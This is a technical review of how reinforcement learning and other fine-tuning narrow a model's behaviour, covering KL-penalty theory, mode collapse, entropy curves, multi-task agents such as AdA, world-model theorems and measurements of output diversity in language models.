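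Without a penalty, the objective no longer has a single posterior as its optimum. Stopping early may serve as a substitute, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. But whether an early stop amounts to a Bayesian update depends on the optimiser. When both moves earn 1 and the probability of staying has fallen to 1%, the walkers' posterior is 62/37/1, while the simple policy gradient has reached 78/21/1. The natural gradient would pass exactly through the posteriors, with β falling as training continued.

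A model may also be unable to represent the posterior. Dymetman showed this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. The posterior spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. The trained model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it couldn't compare the last symbol with the first. At β = 0.1, it produced 0, 0, 0 in 97% of cases, because repeating a symbol was an easy way to be correct. Even when the model could represent the posterior, gradient training from the starting model collapsed at small values of β. The example is tiny, and Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction.

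*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy fell more in RLVR also had confidence that matched their accuracy less well. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a possible reason. Putting all probability on one correct answer is optimal for a training problem, but a model that stays equally certain when the problem changes will make confident mistakes. A Bayesian update might be expected to leave a model with sensible confidence, but the mismatch is only indirect evidence against the Bayesian reading, since the posterior itself is nearly certain when β is small.

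Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The theory describes the target of penalised RL exactly, but predicts less well where a particular training run will end up.

### Whether the penalty protects variety

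Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with common settings the penalised objective itself calls for mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few kinds of good answer. Their argument starts from the ratio between any two answers at the optimum:

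π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low value, the walkers' reward difference of 0.1 between left and right multiplies the ratio of right's probability to left's by e⁻¹⁰⁰. The same problem occurs with an entropy bonus. When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model, so an answer that was a thousand times rarer than another remains so, and lowering β doesn't help.

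*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every action some probability. Both sides have the mathematics right but define collapse differently. At β = 0.001, the walkers' optimum gives going right a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁴, which is above zero but too small to matter to anyone using the model. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is better for coverage, which ignores negligible probabilities.

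The phrase "designed to collapse" goes too far if it suggests that the KL penalty makes the narrowing worse. When left and right earn equal rewards, right is three fifths as probable as left at the penalised optimum, whereas the unpenalised gradient gradually eliminates right. The penalty adds terms to the gradient that pull the ratio of their probabilities back towards its starting value, contrary to Sinha and colleagues' claim that their equation for winner-takes-all training holds regardless of KL penalties. The penalty limits the narrowing, although it can't make a rare correct answer as common as a familiar one.

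Another explanation blames the direction in which the penalty measures KL divergence. Measured from the policy to the starting model, as above, the divergence is called reverse KL, and many researchers expect it to favour a single type of answer. Forward KL measures the other way and has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these intuitions don't carry over directly to penalised RL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* supports them with a proof that a forward KL penalty also allows one strategy to take over. For a reward gap Δ between the best strategy and the next, the 2026 proof shows that all the others together keep at most

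β × (1 − π₀(best)) / Δ

At β = 0.001, that is at most 0.5% for the walkers. The direction of the KL divergence still makes a large practical difference. At the forward KL optimum, the probability of going right is about 0.3%, so it would happen once in a few hundred attempts, while under reverse KL it would never happen.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when a model can't represent its target. In Dymetman's three-symbol example, fitting the model to the correct sequences with forward KL kept its output varied, but only 39% of that output was correct. Training with the reverse KL penalty made nearly all of the output correct, but nearly all of it was the same. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) attributes a loss of variety in image-generating models to the same tendency of reverse KL. A complete explanation of narrowing therefore has to account for the target, the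 algorithm and the model's limits, and theory has not yet established how much each contributes in large language models.

### Performance bought with entropy

The most detailed measurements of this process in language models are of entropy. Cui and colleagues used RL to train 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the average entropy of the models' token choices fell almost to zero, and performance levelled off. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200.

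The relationship followed a simple curve:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a were 0.2 and b 0.7, the score would rise from 16% at an entropy of 1 to 37% at 0.5, and would reach its ceiling of b − a, or 50%, at 0. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of a group of models and predicted the models' final scores with typical errors of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three RL algorithms gave the same curve.

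Their explanation starts from the policy gradient. Entropy falls when the logits of already likely actions rise more than those of unlikely ones, as in the first update in the walkers' table. If staying were the only rewarded action, the three gradients would keep their sizes but change sign. Entropy would at first rise at the same rate, then fall as staying became dominant. RL therefore narrows a policy immediately when it rewards actions that are already likely, and can broaden it temporarily when it rewards rare ones.

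Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model matched this account. Throughout training, likely answers tended to be the rewarded ones, especially on easier problems, and entropy kept falling. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to practical GRPO updates and finds that the change in entropy also depends on how much entropy the policy has left.

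The curve doesn't prove that losing entropy causes the improvement, since training changes both at once. When Cui and colleagues restrained the updates that reduced entropy most, the models reached higher scores, so the ceiling comes from a particular way of training, not from RL in general. They also note that experiments with other models, or with data the model did not generate itself, have shown different patterns.

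Entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety. A model can word the same solution in many ways, so its token entropy can stay high while its answers become more alike. Wu and colleagues found this in some RLVR models, whose average token entropy rose while the entropy of their final answers fell. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* reports that image models produced increasingly similar pictures during training, even though a fixed noise schedule kept the policy's entropy constant.

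## Reinforcement learning over many tasks or without a task reward

Training on reward narrows what a policy does in any one situation, but even a policy that is deterministic in every situation can behave differently across them. Suppose the walkers at the fork get a note each morning naming the only choice that will earn a reward that day, and left, right and staying come up equally often. The best policy has zero entropy on any given day, yet over a year it makes each choice about 120 times. It is also fully steerable, because a different note produces a different choice. The strongest defense of RL against the charge of narrowing is that training on a wide range of tasks can produce a wide range of behavior. However, this doesn't preserve several ways of doing the same task, and it requires a source of tasks.

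### One reward in a rich world

The boldest version of this reply is that one task could be enough. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. These varied demands come from the squirrel's environment, so the choice of reward may matter little. Even an agent that earned 1 point for each round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company to collect pebbles.

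Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error would develop such abilities in practice if their environment were rich enough. This goes further than the claim about squirrels, which is about what a very good policy would have to do, not whether training would find it. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. In the pebble example, picking up the nearest pebble gives a reward immediately, while founding a company gives none until a long series of steps has succeeded. An agent that starts from random behaviour would therefore get a lot of practice at picking up pebbles and probably none at running a company.

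Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction is insufficient because it helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. They add that learning from recordings may solve only problems that the recordings already largely solve. In their example, recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. Conditioning partly answers the first objection, but the second is harder to answer. Their own agents may still learn to predict observations as a way of earning more reward.

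TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism has some force, because whenever a reward-trained agent lacks an ability, a defender can say that its environment wasn't rich enough. A more testable version is that an agent will acquire the abilities its environment repeatedly requires. But then nothing makes the agent keep abilities that the environment doesn't require, and the argument about narrowing applies to all of them.

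Other critics object to reducing everything that matters to one number. The published reply *Scalar reward is not enough* contrasts such rewards with vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) raise the same objection in the context of alignment in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. As Silver and colleagues argue, one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but the weights then fix the trade-off during training. If developers weight speed twice as heavily as quiet when training a cleaning robot, a user with a sleeping baby needs a different policy. Developers could instead train one policy across many weightings, with the current one as an input, but its breadth would again depend on the range of tasks.

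### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) tested the more modest idea of many small tasks, each with its own reward. The DeepMind team trained an agent, AdA, in a simulated 3D world called XLand. Each task combined a landscape, a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some tasks hid the rules, so the agent had to experiment. XLand allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

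During training, AdA got between one and six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next. An experiment that earned no reward in the first attempt could therefore help AdA earn more in the third. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which training over many tasks teaches a network to learn new ones using its memory, without changing its weights. AdA learned to do this from its own experience, whereas Algorithm Distillation needed recordings of other agents learning.

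Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn much from them. Two methods of selecting tasks clearly outperformed random choice. The first compared AdA's score on each new task with that of a policy that did nothing, and used the comparison to decide whether to train on the task. The second, which was more effective, kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most left to gain, and replaced the lowest-ranked task whenever it found a better one. The chosen tasks also became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method was designed to select complex tasks.

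The team then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, its score improved when it had more attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over successive attempts about as quickly as human players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the combination that worked, then collected the right objects more efficiently in later attempts.

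AdA's failures reflected the limits of its training tasks. It couldn't solve a task that required using one object to move another, though humans could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks scored lower than those trained on 25 billion. Agents trained with at most six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13 attempts, while those trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour.

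Large networks were also hard to train by RL from scratch. In one comparison, a network with 265 million parameters in its main part did much worse than one with 23 million. The larger network did better only when, for its first 4 billion training steps, it also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent. The smaller agent had itself been trained by RL, so imitation helped here even without human recordings.

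Many agents trained on varied tasks in 2025 and 2026 start from pretrained language models instead. For K2-Horizon and SEAgent, developers also trained separate specialists by RL before combining them. XLand's tasks share the same controls, physics and kinds of goals, so AdA's success may be weak evidence of how well RL can combine tasks that have less in common.

### Why a general agent must contain a predictor

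Nobody gave AdA a description of XLand's physics, but an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple class of environments. It defines a world model as the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Other researchers use the term for anything from a video generator to a simulator, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

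*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates the idea with a simplified argument. Suppose a lever opens a gate with a probability we don't know. We ask an agent to pursue either of two goals, and to press a red or blue button first to show which it has chosen. One goal is that the lever works on the next pull, and the other is that it fails three times in a row. If the lever works 30% of the time, the chances are 30% and 34.3%, so an optimal agent chooses the three failures. If we ask for four failures instead, their chance is only 24%, so it chooses the single success. From these two choices alone, we can work out that the lever's probability lies between 27.6% and 31.8%.

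Longer sequences give a more precise answer, and the same method works for every action in every state. An observer can therefore reconstruct the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices, even if no one trained the agent to predict anything. The original proof by Richens and colleagues uses goals that specify how many times an outcome should occur. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For an outcome with true probability P, the error in the reconstructed probability is then at most

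√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is 10%, the error for the lever is at most 6.8 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2.2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals at all.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removes these last two assumptions for agents with δ below one half, but the proof for hidden information uses goals that refer to facts the agent may be unable to observe. If goals refer only to what the agent can see, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

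The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct one that makes optimal choices whatever the environment's probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its behaviour. A general agent may also lack accurate estimates for rare events. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents that could handle longer goals yielded more accurate models, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

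The theorem weakens the contrast between prediction and reward. If training on reward produces an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy contains the information needed to predict the agent's environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a policy directly doesn't let developers avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. But the theorem doesn't show which kind of training learns the model more efficiently, and it applies equally to an agent that learned by imitation. It also doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

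The theorem also supports the reply about many tasks more than it supports *Reward is enough*, because it requires competence at many goals. An agent with a single goal may need to know only what matters for that goal. The theorem concerns predictions about what the world does after an action, whereas text pretraining mostly predicts what people write next, and a model could be very good at one and poor at the other.

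### Learning skills that an observer can tell apart

If range has to come from the tasks, an agent might generate its own. In unsupervised RL, it trains in an environment without any task reward, so that it can learn later tasks more quickly. One approach gives the policy an extra input z, a number that identifies a skill. Training draws a value of z, lets the policy act, and rewards it when an observer could work out z from the states it visited. The objective is the mutual information between states and skills:

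I(s; z) = E[log p(s | z) − log p(s)]

Here p(s | z) is how often skill z visits state s, and p(s) is the average over all skills. By Bayes' rule, the expression equals E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)]. A second network can therefore estimate the skill from the state, and the policy receives a higher reward when that network gives the correct skill a higher probability.

Suppose the walkers have three skills, each used equally often. If one always goes left, one always goes right and one always stays, a walker's final position identifies its skill, and the mutual information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If all three skills choose at random, the walkers still reach all three places equally often, but the mutual information is zero. The objective therefore rewards separate behaviours that someone can select, rather than random movement.

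But this objective doesn't prepare an agent for every reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. For any reward that depends only on the state, one of the corners gives the highest average reward, and every corner is best for some reward. They prove that the learned skills always lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward, but the skills don't reach all the corners.

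For example, suppose a walker's surroundings allow only three policies and mixtures of them.

| Policy | Time at the lake | Time on the hill | Time in the cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Policies A and B are easy to tell apart, and each has a KL divergence of 0.45 bits from their average. Policy C has a divergence of only 0.06 bits from that average, so including it would lower the mutual information. Training therefore produces A and B but not C, however many values z can take. If someone later rewards time in the cave, the learned skills earn only half as much as policy C would have.

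In general, Eysenbach and colleagues show that every learned skill must be equally far from the average. Each new skill adds an equation that the average has to satisfy, so apart from special coincidences, there can be only as many distinct skills as states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 3 actions, the method learns at most 10 distinct skills, while there can be up to 59,049 corners. Allowing more values of z only produces duplicate skills.

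They also prove a more favourable result about trainability. The average behaviour of the skills is the best starting point for learning an unknown reward, if the aim is to minimise the worst-case combination of lost reward and distance moved from that starting point. But the proof assumes that later training can directly adjust the share of time the agent spends in each state, which real RL can't do. The analysis also gives each skill its own parameters, whereas in practice the skills share one network's parameters.

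### Reaching goals by predicting the future

Another way to create tasks is to treat any state as a goal. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, did this with contrastive RL, an algorithm that combines prediction with trial and error. The agent acts and stores its experience. From each stored situation s and action a, training picks a state g that came later in the same attempt and mixes it with states from other attempts. A network f then learns to identify the true future by minimising

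−log( exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )

where the sum covers all the candidates. This is cross-entropy loss, as in language-model pretraining, with possible futures in place of tokens. The policy, given a goal, learns to choose actions that f rates as likely to lead there.

Identifying the true future among 512 candidates, the batch size in these experiments, can supply up to 9 bits per example, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt. Wang and colleagues mention RL's shortage of feedback as the usual reason for thinking that it should only fine-tune large models that learned by prediction. Their agents instead explored from scratch, without demonstrations, and used much deeper networks than is normal in RL. Scores are the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

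| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 layers it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the maze wall, although nobody had demonstrated or rewarded vaulting. The deep networks outperformed the other methods on eight of ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, learned faster early on. SAC gained nothing from networks deeper than four layers.

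The agents could also combine parts of different journeys to some extent. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot only on goals at most 3 units away, then tested whether it could cross a maze spanning 6 units. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest goal, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest.

The agent's own exploration was essential. When a deep and a shallow network learned from the experience of a third, the deep learner did much better if the third network was also deep. If the third network was shallow and explored poorly, both learners did badly. On fixed recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments. Prediction provided a richer signal, but the data still had to come from an agent that could reach new places. These agents are general only within their own environments. Each learned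 to reach many goals with one body in one setting, and a goal such as being polite can't be specified as a physical position.

### Humanoids that accept any reward as a prompt

Behavioural foundation models aim to handle arbitrary rewards as well as goal positions. They separate predictions of where a policy will go from the reward at each place. Suppose a walker expects going left to lead to three visits to the lake and one to the cave, and going right to lead to one visit to the lake and four to the cave. If each visit to the lake earns 1, left is worth 3 and right is worth 1. If the reward moves to the cave, left is worth 1 and right is worth 4. The walker can change direction without any new experience because the predicted visits haven't changed.

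*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) used this idea to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. Its forward-backward method replaces the table of visits with two lists of numbers. The forward list F(s, a, z) summarises where an action leads under the policy that z selects, and the backward list B(s′) describes a possible future state. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing gives an estimate of how often the policy will visit s′, with later visits counting for less. To prompt the model with a reward r, the user computes z by averaging r(s) × B(s) over a sample of states. The policy then picks the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z.

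A target pose can also serve as a prompt, with z set to B of that pose. Setting z to the average of B over a recorded movement prompts the model to imitate that movement. In theory, with lists of unlimited length and data covering every state, the method can find the best policy for any reward, so the limit on distinguishable skills does not apply. With lists of realistic length and patchy data, Tirinzoni and colleagues report that such models tend to collapse to a few policies that do poorly on useful tasks. Training can therefore narrow behaviour even without a task reward.

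Their remedy was to use motion-capture recordings of people. A discriminator network learned to tell the model's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy received an extra reward for movements that looked human. The recordings contained body positions but no muscle or motor commands, so a model couldn't simply learn to predict the actions. The recordings showed which movements were worth learning, but RL had to find out how to produce them. Meta Motivo performed competitively with methods designed for individual tasks, and better than earlier unsupervised RL. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) reports that it also runs in real time.

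*OMG* (2026) points out that Meta Motivo and a related model, BFM-Zero, operate close to the level of individual movements. Its own system works at an earlier stage, turning language, audio or human motion into movements for a robot to follow. A humanoid that can adopt any pose on request still needs a way to work out which poses would tidy a kitchen, and a reward that scores body positions doesn't provide that information.

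## What fine-tuning does to a language model's variety and older skills

Fine-tuning can make a language model give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same request. It can also make the model worse at tasks it could do before. Researchers have measured both effects, and only some of the results count against RL. RL tends to preserve older skills better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, and some of the largest losses of variety come from SFT.

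### Early results on RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to judge the results. RLHF produced better summaries than SFT, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which neither version had trained on. But both versions lost about the same amount of quality on news, so the RLHF model was better overall without being better at adapting. In a second comparison, between instruction-following models, RLHF lost much less quality than SFT on the least familiar requests, which contained several steps, but about the same amount on an easier set of new requests.

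RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though they contradicted one another about as often. Even its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety among the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

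When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both quality and variety fell, although the theory of the penalty implies that strengthening it preserves more variety. The trained models were probably some way from the optimum that the theory describes.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied newer models on 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They tested more than 70 models, reported 25 in detail, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. To measure how similar two answers were, they used an embedding program to turn each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists. Answers with nearly the same content have a similarity close to 1. In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. Answers from different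 models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same social media motto word for word.

Answers to unrelated requests have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a low baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models repeat ideas, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

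It is also unknown whether the models are less varied than people. In the part of the original data that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, 90% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They collected human answers in a small pilot but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

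Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the sameness comes from pretraining data, from fine-tuning or from models training on one another's output. Finding out requires comparing a base model with its fine-tuned versions.

### Base models at games and poems

West and Potts (2025) made that comparison in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The fine-tuned versions chose 7 much more often, and Meta's own chat version chose it most of the time. When they asked for ten numbers in one reply, three of the four fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter versions used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. But the fine-tuned models' lists most often contained no repeats, while the base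 models' lists usually contained about three, as ten random draws would.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probability of each of their moves and countered the most likely one. The scores below, for the 70-billion-parameter models, are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

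| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| SFT version | −21 | 6 |
| DPO version | −34 | −30 |
| Full recipe (SFT, DPO and RL) | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's chat version | −50 | −38 |

Most of the decline appeared without any RL on the model's own attempts. In hide-and-seek, the SFT version scored 45 points below the base model and the DPO version another 36 points lower, but the full recipe scored only 3 points below the DPO version. Meta's version, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (which selects the best of several samples), did worst in both games. None of these recipes was designed for such games. RL against an opponent like this one would reward unpredictable play, so the scores reflect what developers chose to train for rather than a general limit of training with reward.

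West and Potts also asked people to compare four-line poems by the base model and two fine-tuned versions. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences followed pleasantness more closely than originality. The sample was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but the result suggests that the tastes of the people who rate answers may contribute to the loss of variety.

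### Raters' taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, develop this explanation. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a reward model trained on their choices will learn a reward of roughly this form:

r(y) = v(y) + α × log π₀(y)

Here v(y) is the real value of answer y, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty of strength β gives

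π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(v(y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose that going left and going right are equally valuable to the walkers. Without the bias, the penalised optimum keeps their original ratio of 5 to 3. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes about 21 to 1. A small taste for the typical therefore removes most of the variety among equally good answers.

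*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Typical answers may also be easier to read, which would make them better, not just more familiar. The explanation covers training on human preferences, but not RLVR or SFT on narrow data.

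The paper's remedy is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The table shows the average variety of 30 answers, measured as 100 × (1 − their similarity).

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

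Human judges ranked the three methods in the same order on every task. More than half of each gain came from asking for several answers at once, because a model is unlikely to repeat the same joke in a list. Asking for probabilities as well may not help in general. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers within 100 tries with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

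### Lost answers or changed defaults

If a different prompt brings an answer back, training hasn't erased it. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that its prompts recover about two thirds of the base model's variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, made the answers more varied by their embedding measures. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and many more answers couldn't be classified.

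For open-ended requests, then, most of the lost variety seems to be a change in default behaviour. Coverage still falls for some prompts. A model may give the less common coffee jokes almost no probability when someone asks for one joke, but a reasonable probability when someone asks for five. A person who wants more variety can easily ask again, but RL sends the same prompt thousands of times and so gets only the default behaviour.

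A model's narrow default can also affect other models trained on its output. In one experiment from *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, another model solved them, and a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the solutions. Before this training, the small model averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests. Its average fell to 34.5% when the problems came from ordinary prompts and rose to 45.5% when they came from the new prompts.

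However, fine-tuning does remove some steerability. West and Potts explicitly asked for a random number and still got too many 7s. The instruction-tuned models that Sorensen and colleagues tested had also lost some steerability. It is unknown whether a better prompt would restore the remaining third of the base model's variety.

### Narrow data and reward

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, come closest to separating the effects of data and reward. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The Think versions first learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by only two teacher models. The Instruct versions started from Think's SFT version and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero versions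 went straight from the base model to RL.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Versions | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
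| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training by prediction on narrow data reduced variety the most, as the prediction objective implies. The wider data in the Instruct line restored some variety, but DPO then removed much of it.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence in favour of reward than it looks, because the RL-Zero versions also changed less. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They kept nearly all their variety in creative writing, but a judging model rated their stories no better than the base model's. RL did narrow answers sharply in places. On the school mathematics test, the RL stage alone reduced the variety of the Instruct model's answers by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

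RL may also have shaped the training data that reduced Olmo's variety. Both of Think's teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were trained with RL, which may have already narrowed the range of answers they passed on. The comparison shows at which stage Olmo lost its variety, but not how much of the loss came from the teachers' RL. Training a student on equally skilled teachers that never used RL would help to measure this, if such teachers existed.

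Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On two programming tests, most of the decline in variety came from fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the decline remained on mathematics and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models both wrote better stories than the base model more than 97% of the time, but their stories were much more alike. The wording of the Think model's stories became more varied while their content became more similar, so measuring only word choice would not have revealed the loss.

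Variety among correct answers has practical value. An RL-Zero version and Think with its written reasoning switched off each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the RL-Zero version, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and by only 7 for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate but generally no more varied. They conclude from this that changes at the time of use can't restore variety on their own. The finding rules out the reasoning format as the main cause of the lost variety, but the experiments with reworded prompts show that other changes at the time of use do help.

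### Why RL forgets less

SFT and RL also differ in how they affect skills outside the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with each method to compare models with equal scores on the new task, and tested them on unrelated skills such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. The RL versions kept nearly all their older skills. The SFT versions lost a lot, especially when trained on mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp declines elsewhere. The pattern was the same for a robot-control model trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so the difference didn't depend on one.

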